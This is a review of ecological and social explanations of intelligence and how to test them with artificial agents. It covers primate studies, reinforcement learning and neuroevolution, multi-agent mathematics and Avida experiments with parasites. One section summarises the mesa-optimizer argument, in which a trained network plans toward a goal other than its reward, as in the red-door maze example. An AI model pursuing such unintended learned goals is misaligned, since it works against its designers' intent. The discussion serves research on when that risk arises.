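# Controlled experiments on ecological and social pressure in artificial agents

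## Ecological and social explanations of intelligence, and why to test them in artificial agents

Biologists have long asked why some animals evolved flexible intelligence, the ability to cope with situations that instinct and habit do not cover. The two main explanations are that it evolved to deal with food and the physical world, or that it evolved to deal with other minds. Researchers have tested both mainly by comparing living species, but after decades of work they still disagree. Another approach is to study artificial agents, which are computer programs that perceive a simulated world, act in it, and improve over many generations or many rounds of practice. An experimenter can make food harder to find while leaving the other agents unchanged, or do the reverse, and repeat the experiment many times. The results also matter to AI safety researchers, because the pressures that produce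 intelligence may also lead a trained network to plan towards goals that nobody gave it.

### The two hypotheses

According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, intelligence evolved because food is hard to get. An animal has to find it, sometimes dig it out or crack it open, remember where and when more will appear, and adjust when the supply changes. The primatologist Katharine Milton developed the idea from field work on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, described in her Scientific American article *Diet and Primate Evolution*. Howler monkeys and spider monkeys both live there and are about the same size. Howlers rely on young leaves, which are plentiful, while spider monkeys live mostly on ripe fruit. Spider monkeys often visit five, ten or more fruiting trees in a day, compared with one or two for howlers, and their brains weigh about twice as much. Milton proposed that the larger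 brain was worth having because it helped the animal remember where scattered trees were and when each would have ripe fruit.

Diet could produce the same contrast without any puzzle-solving. Brains use a lot of energy, and leaves supply little. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that a shift to leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains, perhaps because leaf-eaters spend the energy on large guts instead. Field evidence has also gone against the route-finding part of Milton's idea. Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, used drones to map almost every fruiting *Dipteryx* tree on the same island and tracked 42 animals of four species that all ate its fruit. They measured foraging efficiency as the time each animal spent active in the trees divided by the distance it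 travelled that day. Spider monkeys and capuchin monkeys did no better than two smaller-brained relatives of the raccoon. Coatis, which had the smallest brains for their body size, travelled about as far each day as capuchins, roughly 3.5 kilometres, but spent 138 minutes active in the trees compared with the capuchins' 83. However, one tree species supplied most of the fruit during the study, so spider monkeys may still benefit from their larger brains during the rest of the year, when they have to track many species that ripen at different times.

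In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) argued that the higher mental faculties of primates are an adaptation to the complications of living in a group, an idea known as the social intelligence hypothesis. A monkey has to compete with its neighbours, cooperate with some of them, and keep track of rank and alliances, while the neighbours respond to whatever it does. Humphrey added that primates also apply habits of thought suited to social problems to inanimate things, for better or worse. Robin Dunbar later gave the hypothesis its best-known form, the social brain hypothesis, by relating the size of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) to group size.

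MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, gave a social and a non-social task to 96 lemurs from six species with different typical group sizes. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the non-social one, which fits Humphrey's main claim but fits less well with the spillover. A much larger study, also led by MacLean, tested 567 animals from 36 species and gives more support to the ecological explanation. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, reports that self-control in that study rose with the variety of the diet, regardless of social group size.

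Both hypotheses could be right. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, ties growth in brain size to large groups, which protect their members from predators, but finds that substantial growth was possible only for species that moved to a more fruit-based diet. On this account, primates needed larger brains to live in large groups, and fruit provided the energy for them.

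Comparisons across species cannot settle whether ecological or social pressures drove the evolution of intelligence, because the candidate causes vary together. Milton's spider monkeys forage in small, changing groups and call to one another over long distances, while howlers move as a single unit, so the two species differ in social life as well as in diet. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, found that across 68 genera, tool use, the extraction of hidden food, deception and coalition-forming all fall on one statistical component, which accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in the behaviours they scored. When causes overlap like this, the choice of variables can determine which hypothesis the data support. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tested every combination of six common predictors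 on 40 primate species, so each predictor appeared in 32 models. The share of fruit in the diet significantly predicted the size of the whole brain in 26 of those models and the size of the neocortex in none. The number of females in the group predicted the neocortex in all 32 and the whole brain in only four. Body size alone explained 94 per cent of the variation in brain size, which leaves little for either hypothesis to explain. Even a clean correlation would not show the direction of cause, since a brain that grew for some other reason might be what allows a species to live in larger groups. Researchers also cannot rerun a species' evolution. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, make this point about the expansion of the human brain, which happened once, and recommend experiments inside computer models instead.

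### Two kinds of artificial agent

In such experiments, ecological pressure means selection or training pressure from the non-living world and from food, including layout, scarcity, change and hidden information. Social pressure means selection or training pressure from other agents whose behaviour affects an agent's own success. Because the experimenter designs the environment, they can in principle vary each pressure separately.

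Most of the agents are neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The network takes in what the agent perceives, such as the contents of the nearest squares on a map, and outputs an action, such as a step north. This mapping from perceptions to actions is called the agent's policy. Nobody writes the policy by hand. It emerges as the weights change, which happens in two main ways.

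In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action: +1 for a piece of food, say, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent tries things out, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. What the algorithm tries to maximise is usually the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, food that lies 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of food within reach. Reward is only a training signal. The network need not contain any representation of it, let alone want it.

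Neuroevolution changes a network's weights or structure by mutation and selection. The experimenter might start with 200 random networks, run each for one lifetime in the simulated world, and score it by the food it gathered or the offspring it left. The best scorers leave copies with small random changes, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. No individual has to learn during its life. Mutation can also add and remove units, so the network's size can evolve, whereas in most reinforcement learning the experimenter fixes the size beforehand.

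Both methods involve chance, in the starting weights, the agent's exploration and the mutations, so two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies. Experimenters therefore repeat each condition. Each independent run of a condition is called a replicate and has its own random seed, the number that initializes the computer's random number generator. Testing one trained agent for ten thousand episodes describes that agent very precisely but still counts as only one replicate.

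An experiment on artificial agents can show whether a given pressure is enough to produce a given ability in a system whose make-up is fully known, though it can't establish what happened to the ancestors of spider monkeys. It can also show whether the ability fails to appear without that pressure.

### Mesa-optimizers and the conditions said to favour them

The link to AI safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The worry is that it may find a network that is also an optimizer. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer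 and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by its designer. The kind of mesa-optimizer that matters most here is a learned planner, a trained network that internally represents possible future actions, evaluates them and acts on the result.

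The objective inside such a network need not match the reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Training therefore rewards "reach the door" and "reach something red" equally. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of the door. An agent with only reflexes would often just fail in an unfamiliar maze, whereas one that plans can work out a new route to the wrong goal.

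Their main argument about when mesa-optimizers will appear concerns diversity. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can tune reflexes for every version, which divides the effort by N, or it can build a network that does x bits of searching on the spot, at a cost of f(x). The optimization power applied to any one version is then

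(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. One more bit of built-in search adds a whole bit in every version and costs only f′(x)/N, so it pays for as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. Some invented numbers make the effect visible. Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 versions the best x is 5, out of a total of about 1,000 bits, and reflexes do nearly all the work. With 100 versions the best x is 50 out of 125. With 200 versions it is 100 out of 100, and search does everything. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it leans hard on the assumption that the versions have nothing in common. Where they share structure, reflexes tuned on one version carry over to the next and the case for search weakens.

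Compression is a separate reason that training might produce general problem-solving. A general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than the list of turns through one long maze, so training with a strong enough bias towards simple solutions might find the general procedure even if it used only one maze. The presence of people may matter too, because people optimize, and a network that has the machinery to predict them might reuse it to do its own optimizing.

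A penalty on computing time, however, favours reflexes worked out in advance. Training also tends to move by small improvements, and a partly built search algorithm may earn no reward, so training can fail to reach a planner that would perform very well. The kind of agent might also matter. Biological evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this favours compact brain designs. Reinforcement learning usually sets each weight directly and so lacks this pressure, as does any neuroevolution that mutates the weights one by one.

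Ecological pressure maps fairly naturally onto the diversity argument, since shifting layouts and food supplies raise N. Social pressure is harder to place, because Hubinger and colleagues wrote about modelling humans, and their point does not automatically apply to artificial opponents. An agent has no reason to represent a planner if its rival runs on a fixed reflex. A rival that keeps changing its behaviour also raises N, so a social setting could favour planning through variety alone, even if the agent never models another mind. This is all theory, as Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments and described the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. If experiments showed that one of the two pressures reliably produces planners, designers would know before training which regimes to watch, and which to avoid if they did not want a planner.

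### Capability, size and planning

Discussions of the evolution of intelligence often conflate what makes agents capable, what makes networks or brains large, and what makes agents plan, which need to be measured differently. Capability is measured by performance, such as how much food an agent gathers, how often it beats a rival, and whether it still does so in unfamiliar worlds. Size is measured by the number of units or weights in a network, or by the volume of brain tissue in an animal. Planning happens between perception and action, so establishing that an agent plans requires evidence from inside its network.

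Brain size, cognitive ability, selection for intelligence and planning do not always go together. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchins and gorillas, whose cognitive abilities do not match their brain size relative to body size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss a simulation in which human brain size increases as a by-product of selection on fertility, without any selection for intelligence. An agent can also be capable without planning. For example, it can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a short list of rules.

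If Hubinger and colleagues are right about compression, a tight limit on a network's size should push training towards a planner, because a compact search procedure can replace many separate reflexes. But they also expect larger networks to have more room for a planner. An experiment that reports only scores, or only the number of units, cannot show which effect is stronger.

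## Turning the two pressures into experimental settings

A simulation can test the two hypotheses only if each is expressed as a set of features that the experimenter can turn up or down. Researchers who train several agents together already separate the physical world from the other agents in it. Melting Pot, a collection of test games introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), builds each game from a substrate (the map, objects and rules of physics) and a background population (the other agents). Agents under test already know the substrate but have never met the background population, so a poor score suggests that they have trouble dealing with unfamiliar agents. An experimenter can use the same division to vary ecological pressure through the substrate and social pressure through the background population.

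### The settings

Six settings cover the ecological side. Spatial layout is the arrangement of walls, open ground and food. The number of distinct levels is how many instances of the environment, such as individual mazes, the agent trains on. In the mazes of *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), the positions of the goal and obstacles vary between levels, while the movement rules and reward stay the same. An agent that trains on one maze can memorise a route, but this won't help much if it trains on ten thousand. The number of levels is the N in Hubinger and colleagues' argument about search, provided the levels require different behaviour.

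Change within a lifetime means that food or walls move during an episode, so what the agent saw at the start goes out of date. Predictability of change is how well past moves can be used to forecast the next one. It affects how useful memory is, not just how hard the world is. If food patches move at random, remembering where they used to be is useless, and a reflex that heads for the nearest visible food may work as well as any other strategy. If they follow a cycle, an agent with a memory can get to the next location early. Hidden information is anything relevant to choosing the right action that the agent can't currently see. Scarcity is how little food there is for each agent that needs it.

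The social side has five settings. The first is whether other agents are present. The second is whether the agents have conflicting or common interests, which depends on how their rewards are linked. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, switched between the two by changing only the reward rule. Agents competed when those on the same square split the reward they found there, and had a common interest when each agent received the average of all rewards. The third setting is diversity, the number of different policies the agent meets. The fourth is whether the other agents react within an episode, and the fifth is whether they adapt across training. These last two are easy to confuse, and the mathematics helps to separate them.

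### How other agents enter the mathematics

In the single-agent case, the agent chooses action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Each episode uses a level drawn from a distribution the experimenter chose beforehand. Neither the transition probabilities nor the level distribution changes as the agent learns, so it faces a fixed distribution of decision problems. This holds even if the food moves during an episode, because whatever drives the movement, such as a clock, can be included in the state.

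With other agents present, the standard model is a Markov game, in which every agent chooses an action, the next state depends on all the actions, and each agent has its own reward. For one other agent, the transitions that the studied agent experiences are

P(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π_other(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

Here b is an action of the other agent, and π_other(b|s) is the probability that its policy chooses b in state s. P(s′|s,a,b), the physics of the world, is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the two agents do a and b. Σ_b sums over every action open to the other agent. The left-hand side is therefore an average of P(s′|s,a,b), weighted by how likely the other agent is to choose each action. Rewards are averaged in the same way.

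Suppose the agent and a rival each stand one step from the same berry, and a coin toss decides who gets it if both go. If the rival goes for the berry one time in five, the agent's probability of getting it by going is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. After more training, the rival goes nine times in ten, and the probability drops to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, even though neither the physics nor the agent's policy has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) identifies it as the basic difference between learning alone and learning among others.

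If the opponent's policy stays fixed for the whole run, every term in the sum is constant, and the left-hand side is an ordinary table of transition probabilities. A programmer could write that table into the simulator and delete the opponent, and the agent's experience would have the same statistics. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) accordingly describe agents with unchanging policies as effectively part of the environment in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. If the opponent has a memory, the state has to include what the opponent remembers, which the studied agent usually can't see.

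A frozen opponent can still be harder to deal with than a wall. The table may describe a hunter that cuts off escape routes, and an agent might do best by learning to predict the hunter. The equivalence shows that the mathematics of a single agent still applies when experimenters increase presence, conflict, diversity and reaction, and stops applying only when other agents adapt across training.

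Other agents can change during training in two ways. Replayed agents change as recorded in an earlier run, whatever the studied agent does. Live agents learn or evolve alongside the studied agent, so its behaviour affects what they become. This is called co-adaptation. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Al-Shedivat and colleagues that was close to replay. After each encounter, the learner met a version of its opponent that had trained for one more step against copies of itself (self-play). The learner had no part in that training.

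A small game shows why the difference matters. The learner picks a number x and the opponent a number y. The learner scores xy and the opponent −xy. A larger x is always better against a fixed positive y, but it can backfire against an opponent that adjusts, because the larger x is, the more the opponent gains by lowering y. Kim and colleagues trained one learner with a method that ignores its influence on the opponent's learning, and its score after both sides had adjusted got worse as training went on. A learner whose method took that influence into account converged on a winning strategy. Ignoring the influence is harmless against a replayed opponent, because the learner can't affect how it plays. Kim and colleagues also point out that the experimenter can control how fast the other agents change by choosing how many episodes they play between updates.

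Adaptation across training is different from reaction within an episode. A frozen hunter can still react, because its policy's input includes the agent's position, so it turns when the agent turns. A guard on a fixed patrol does not react, but it adapts if an algorithm redraws the route between episodes to cover the places where the agent got through. An opponent with a memory can seem to adapt within an episode even if its weights are frozen. During a long match of rock-paper-scissors, for example, it could detect that the agent favours rock and switch to paper. That counts as reaction here, as long as nothing carries over to the next episode.

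### Hard cases

Under the definitions used here, a predator exerts social pressure, because it is another agent whose behaviour affects the studied agent's success. This makes sense for an experiment, since a predator can react and adapt just as a rival can. But biologists usually treat predators as part of an animal's ecology, and Humphrey's hypothesis is about life among groupmates, so a finding that predators produce flexible intelligence would not by itself support it.

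A parasite also exerts social pressure, even if it never perceives or responds to its host, because its lineage can evolve around the host's defences over generations. Experiments on digital organisms can separate the effect of parasites' presence from the effect of their evolution by freezing or replaying the parasites.

Rivals that only deplete food are harder to classify. They affect the agent's success, so they meet the definition of social pressure, but their effect on the agent may be no different from that of scarce food. One check is to remove the rivals and have food vanish at the times and places where they took it in an earlier run. If agents trained this way turn out the same, the rivals mattered only through scarcity. Otherwise, the rivals' responses to the agent probably mattered too, for instance because they raced for whichever patch it was approaching.

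The most awkward case is a program that makes mazes harder as the agent improves. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, named this approach unsupervised environment design. The designer leaves some features of the world open, such as wall positions, and a generator sets them based on the agent's current policy. A generator that doesn't use the policy samples levels at random, while one trained to minimise the agent's reward tends to build mazes with no route to the goal. In their method, PAIRED, a second agent attempts the same mazes, and the generator's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. An impossible maze gives the generator no reward, since both agents fail. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, and these get harder as the first agent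 learns.

Some adaptive generators are not trained networks. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) makes small edits to levels and keeps those with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler rule, favouring levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten and to 0 when it always succeeds or always fails.

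Such a generator is best classed as ecological pressure that adapts, because it has no body in the maze, eats nothing there, and never meets the agent. It and a live opponent cannot be told apart from the mathematics alone. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) formulates training as a two-player game, min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ), in which the agent chooses a policy π to minimize regret and the generator chooses a level θ to maximize it. A live opponent adds another agent to the world and also makes the problem change in response to the learner. Experiments can separate these two effects by comparing it with a frozen opponent, which has only the first, and a level generator, which has only the second.

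### Measuring how much social intelligence a world demands

Adding agents to a world does not guarantee that any of them will need social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, imagine two agents that each solve a separate copy of the same maze and receive the average of their two rewards. Each agent's reward depends on the other, but neither agent's actions affect what the other does. They propose detecting such cases by putting an agent in the same world with different sets of other agents and comparing the results.

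Action dependency is the average difference in an agent's actions between two sets of companions. Reward dependency is the average difference in its rewards. One version of reward dependency is |R₁ − R₂| / (|R₁| + |R₂|), where R₁ and R₂ are the agent's average rewards with each set. An agent that collects 60 items with one set of companions and 40 with the other has a reward dependency of 20/100, or 0.2. The paired mazes can have high reward dependency, but they have no action dependency once the agent has finished learning.

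Another measure, slot reward dependency, is the correlation between the rewards of two positions in the game, from −1 for pure conflict to +1 for a shared reward. Its average over a whole game can be misleading. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's predator-prey game has three predators and one prey, so the three pairs of predators have a correlation of +1 and the three predator-prey pairs have −1. The average is 0, even though each agent's reward is tightly linked to every other agent's.

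They also try to measure the benefit of anticipating others. For competition, they take the agent's average reward against a non-random opponent, subtract its average reward against a random one, and halve the result. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Against a random opponent, every strategy averages 0. Against one that always shows heads, an agent that has noticed this wins every round, so the benefit is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. But noticing it takes little intelligence, and a cleverer opponent would lower the score. The measure is therefore useful for detecting opponents that an agent can exploit, but not for judging how hard they are to understand.

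All of these scores depend on who the companions are. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo examined five games, from matching pennies to robot football, and found that a bad choice of companions could reduce action and reward dependency to zero in every one. This is partly because the measures compare different companions. Three identical hunters would score zero however dangerous they were, unless the comparison also included a different kind of agent, such as a random one.

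Judging how demanding a social world is requires knowing how intelligent its inhabitants are, which makes the measurement circular. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues address this with a theoretical construction called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with randomly chosen programs, mostly very simple ones, lets them interact in random worlds, replaces the poor performers and repeats. Each generation should make a more demanding society for the next. Nobody could run the full process, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested what happens when simple agents share a world of nine squares. Each of their three learning algorithms kept a table of values for the situations it met. Alone, the learners slowly approached the score of a simple hand-written rule, slightly above 0.5. With five other agents present, they did no better than chance. Removing the two strongest competitors barely helped,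 and the learners still scored below 0.02 after 10,000 steps. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the tables, because each extra agent multiplies the number of situations, even if it only moves at random. When only the three learners remained, two of them got close to 0.2, but this took 100,000 steps. A fall in score after adding agents is therefore weak evidence that the world requires social intelligence. Neural networks might be less affected, because they can treat similar situations alike.

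Hernández-Orallo has since worked on grading tasks by their content. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use a scale of "mind modelling and social cognition" that runs from 0 to 5+. In level 1 tasks it helps to detect or copy others, and in level 2 tasks it helps to associate their behaviour with what prompts it. Level 3 requires inferring what someone believes or wants, level 4 requires reasoning about it explicitly, and level 5+ requires combining the beliefs and intentions of several agents. They built the scale for questions put to language models, but its terms can also describe tasks in simulated worlds. However, a description of a task can't show whether a trained agent has found a shortcut.

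Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for shortcuts by studying trained agents in 37 cooperative scenarios. They compared networks with and without memory, and memory reliably improved the score in only 16 scenarios (43 per cent). To measure hidden social information, they calculated how much one agent's history and current view help to predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own history and view predict. This quantity was above a shuffled baseline in 26 scenarios (70 per cent), including many where memory did not reliably help. In Overcooked, a cooking game, it was above the baseline in one of five layouts in the original version, where every agent sees everything, and in nine of eleven in a later version that deliberately hides information from teammates.

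These results depend on the agents that Tessera and colleagues trained as well as on the worlds. In Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards, memory brought no significant gain, which they attribute to their algorithms failing to use it well. A low score can therefore mean either that the world requires little of the agents or that the agents never learned to do what it requires.

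### A 20×20 foraging grid

Suppose the studied agent lives for 500 steps on a grid of 400 squares and moves one square per step. Food grows in four patches, and an eaten item reappears in its patch after 50 steps. The values below are illustrative.

| Setting | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial layout (complexity) | No inner walls | Walls on 120 squares, with every open square reachable |
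| Number of distinct levels | 1 map | 10,000 maps |
| Change within a lifetime | Patches stay put | Patches move every 50 steps |
| Predictability of change | New sites chosen at random | Sites follow a fixed cycle of four |
| Hidden information | Agent sees the whole grid | Agent sees food and walls only in an 11×11 window |
| Scarcity | 10 items per patch | 2 items per patch |
| Presence of others | None | 3 other foragers |
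| Common interest, w | w = 0: agent earns what it eats | w = 1: agent earns the group's average |
| Diversity of others | 3 copies of one policy | 3 policies drawn each episode from a pool of 50 |
| Reaction within an episode | Others follow set routes | Others respond to what they see, including the agent |
| Adaptation across training | Others are frozen | Others update after every 10 episodes with the agent |

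The agent's reward is (1 − w) × its own food + w × the group's average. With w at 0.5, an agent that eats 8 items in a group that averages 4 gets a reward of 6. The 11×11 window is the same size as in Melting Pot, according to *RPM* (2022), and covers at most 121 of the 400 squares.

Some of these settings affect each other. With 10 items per patch, the grid can supply at most 400 items in a lifetime. Adding three foragers cuts each agent's equal share to 100, so it also increases scarcity. Planting four times as much food would restore the share, but food would then cover 160 squares and be much easier to find. Conflict also depends on scarcity, because at w = 0 the other foragers do not harm the agent if there is more food than everyone can eat.

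The window hides food and walls but not the other foragers. If it hid them too, the agent would have to predict their unseen behavior, which *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes as the additional task an agent faces when other agents are present. But leaving them visible means that a distant crowd may reveal where the food is.

Predictability matters only when the patches move, so the ecological settings give 48 combinations. The social settings give 17, one without other agents and 16 with them. Testing all 816 resulting conditions with ten replicates each would take 8,160 training runs, so a practical experiment has to vary a few settings and hold the rest fixed.

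## Digital organisms facing parasites, predators and obstacles

Two experiments came close to changing one pressure at a time in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. One exposed the organisms to parasites, and the other to predators and barriers. Two more recent studies used neural networks instead, and their results depended heavily on the size or difficulty of the world. None of the four studies tested its agents for planning.

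### How Avida works

Both experiments on digital organisms ran in Avida, software that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. An Avida organism is a short program with its own simulated processor. Its genome is a list of simple instructions, such as moving a number from one storage slot to another. In the standard version, some instructions copy the genome into fresh memory, one instruction at a time, and the copy then splits off as an offspring. Copying is imperfect, so an offspring may have a changed, extra or missing instruction. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) that most mutations are harmful, but occasionally one lets its carrier reproduce faster, and the carrier's descendants spread.

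The organisms compete for processor time and sometimes for food or space. An organism that gets more processor time runs its program faster and so reproduces sooner. The experimenter decides what earns processor time or food, but an organism succeeds if it leaves descendants. Nobody scores the organisms or picks the parents, unlike in the neuroevolution procedure described earlier.

In many Avida experiments, organisms earn resources by performing logic functions on binary numbers. Their only logic instruction is NAND, which takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Combinations of NANDs can produce every other logic function, and the minimum number needed is an objective measure of a function's complexity. NOT, which flips a bit, needs one NAND, with the same bit as both inputs. AND needs two and OR needs three. EQU, which returns 1 when two bits match, needs five, and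 the shortest program that performs it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together. Avida's unit of time is the update, in which the average organism executes 30 instructions.

### Live, frozen and replayed parasites

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) tested whether parasites could drive hosts towards complex functions without larger rewards for harder ones. Hosts could survive by performing any of nine logic functions, and a hard function brought no greater reward than an easy one. In an earlier Avida experiment, 23 of 50 populations had evolved the function EQU, but harder functions brought larger rewards, so populations were rewarded for the steps towards it.

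The parasites are also self-copying programs, but they live inside hosts and take 80 per cent of a host's processor time. A parasite can infect a host only if the two perform at least one function in common. A host that performs only AND is therefore safe from a parasite that performs only NOT and OR. Each run lasted 500,000 updates, had room for 14,400 hosts, and began with a single host that performed only NOT. In half of the 100 main runs, 400 parasites that also performed only NOT entered after 2,000 updates, and hosts and parasites then evolved together.

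EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with live parasites and in none of the 50 without parasites. Zaman and colleagues also averaged the complexity of each host's hardest function over the population. They compared treatments with the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every run of one treatment with every run of another. The test statistic was 2,304 out of a possible 2,500, so the population with live parasites was more complex in about 92 per cent of pairs.

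Complexity also rose a little without parasites. Zaman and colleagues attribute this to a "drunkard's walk", a random walk with a limit on one side. The first host already had the simplest function that could keep it alive, so any host that became simpler died, while a few that happened to become more complex survived.

The main comparison shows that live parasites make a difference, but not why. They might push hosts towards harder functions just by being present, by changing over time, or by responding to what the hosts do. Zaman and colleagues ran four more treatments to separate these possibilities.

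The cured treatment repeated the live runs with the same random seeds but removed every parasite at the halfway point. The frozen treatment took the mix of parasite genomes present halfway through a live run and kept it fixed throughout a new run. Whenever a parasite reproduced, the software gave its offspring a genome drawn at random from this mix instead of the parent's. The number of parasites could still rise and fall, but the parasites couldn't evolve. The replayed treatment used the same method, except that the mix changed every 1,000 updates to match the record of an earlier live run. This design also works for reinforcement learning if the experimenter saves the other agents' policies during training.

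The challenge treatment used no evolving populations. Starting from the ancestral host, Zaman and colleagues generated mutants until they found one that resisted the parasite, then generated mutant parasites until they found one that could infect that host, and so on for up to 50 rounds. They abandoned a sequence if none of 500,000 mutants was suitable. Of 100 sequences, 56 completed all 50 rounds.

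| Treatment | Parasites | Against no parasites | Against live parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Evolve with the hosts | More complex in 92% of pairs (p < 0.001) | – |
| Cured | Live for the first half, then none | More complex in 68% (p = 0.002) | Less complex in 78% (p < 0.001) |
| Frozen | Fixed mix from the middle of a live run | More complex in about 68% (p = 0.003) | Less complex in about 79% (p < 0.001) |
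| Replayed | Change as recorded in a live run | More complex in about 62% (p = 0.034) | Less complex in about 77% (p < 0.001) |
| Challenge | One mutant at a time | No detectable difference (p = 0.43) | Less complex in 85% (p < 0.001) |

Hosts evolved the least complexity without parasites, more with frozen or replayed parasites, and the most with live ones. The gain from frozen parasites comes from facing a varied set of parasites at all. Frozen parasites are effectively part of the environment, so a suitably difficult non-living environment might have had the same effect. Replayed parasites also change over time, but there is no sign that this helped, since hosts facing them did no better relative to the no-parasite runs than hosts facing frozen ones. Zaman and colleagues attribute the further gain from live parasites to reciprocal adaptation. Hosts cured of their parasites kept only part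 of the complexity that live parasites had produced, which suggests that the pressure also has to continue.

The frozen and replayed runs also began with 1,500 parasites instead of 400, because these parasites were sometimes poor at infecting the ancestral host and might otherwise have died out. Starting with more parasites should have made those runs harsher, so it doesn't obviously explain why their hosts ended up simpler. A live treatment that also began with 1,500 would have shown whether the starting number mattered.

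Parasite extinctions are a bigger problem. The parasites died out in 12 of the live runs, nearly always after the hosts had evolved EQU or XOR, a function that needs four NANDs. They died out in only 3 of the 49 frozen runs but in 30 of the replayed ones, including those 12. Most replayed hosts therefore spent part of the run without parasites, much like the cured hosts. This is a result of breaking the feedback, because recorded parasites can't follow a host lineage that diverges from the recorded one, but it could also be seen as an artefact that makes replay look weaker than it is. If these extinctions explain why live parasites had a larger effect, then the advantage of live parasites is that they keep up with their hosts and so maintain the pressure. An experimenter could check this by topping up the replayed parasites so that hosts in both treatments have the same infection rate. The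 frozen runs were less affected by extinctions, and they also fell well short of the live ones.

### Why the hosts kept moving to harder functions

The rules of this world don't support the obvious explanation, an arms race. In an arms race, a stronger defence, such as a thicker shell, beats every weaker attack. A host that performs EQU has no such advantage, because any parasite that performs EQU can infect it, however simple the parasite's other functions are. Hosts and parasites could have cycled between two easy functions forever. The first new function to evolve was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT.

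Zaman and colleagues propose that the parasite population has a kind of memory, a record of past hosts held in its mix of genomes rather than in any individual parasite. Individual parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, while most hosts performed only one. When hosts abandoned a function, many parasites could still perform it, so hosts could not escape by returning to it. They had to find functions that the parasites had not yet encountered, and these became harder as the easy ones ran out.

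The hosts' family trees fit this account. With live parasites, the most recent common ancestor of the final hosts typically lived 3 per cent of the way through the run, compared with 70 per cent without parasites. Several host lineages therefore survived side by side for most of the run, so parasites benefited from being able to infect several types. For each function, Zaman and colleagues also measured the share of parasites that could not infect a host performing only that function. The functions that protected against the largest share of parasites became more complex during the run.

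The challenge treatment was designed to test the memory explanation, since keeping only one mutant at each step removes most of the benefit of the ability to infect older hosts. As predicted, the hosts ended up no more complex than hosts without parasites. However, the treatment also removed competition among hosts and replaced 500,000 updates of evolution with 50 rounds of selection by the experimenters, so the loss of memory may not be the only reason for the result.

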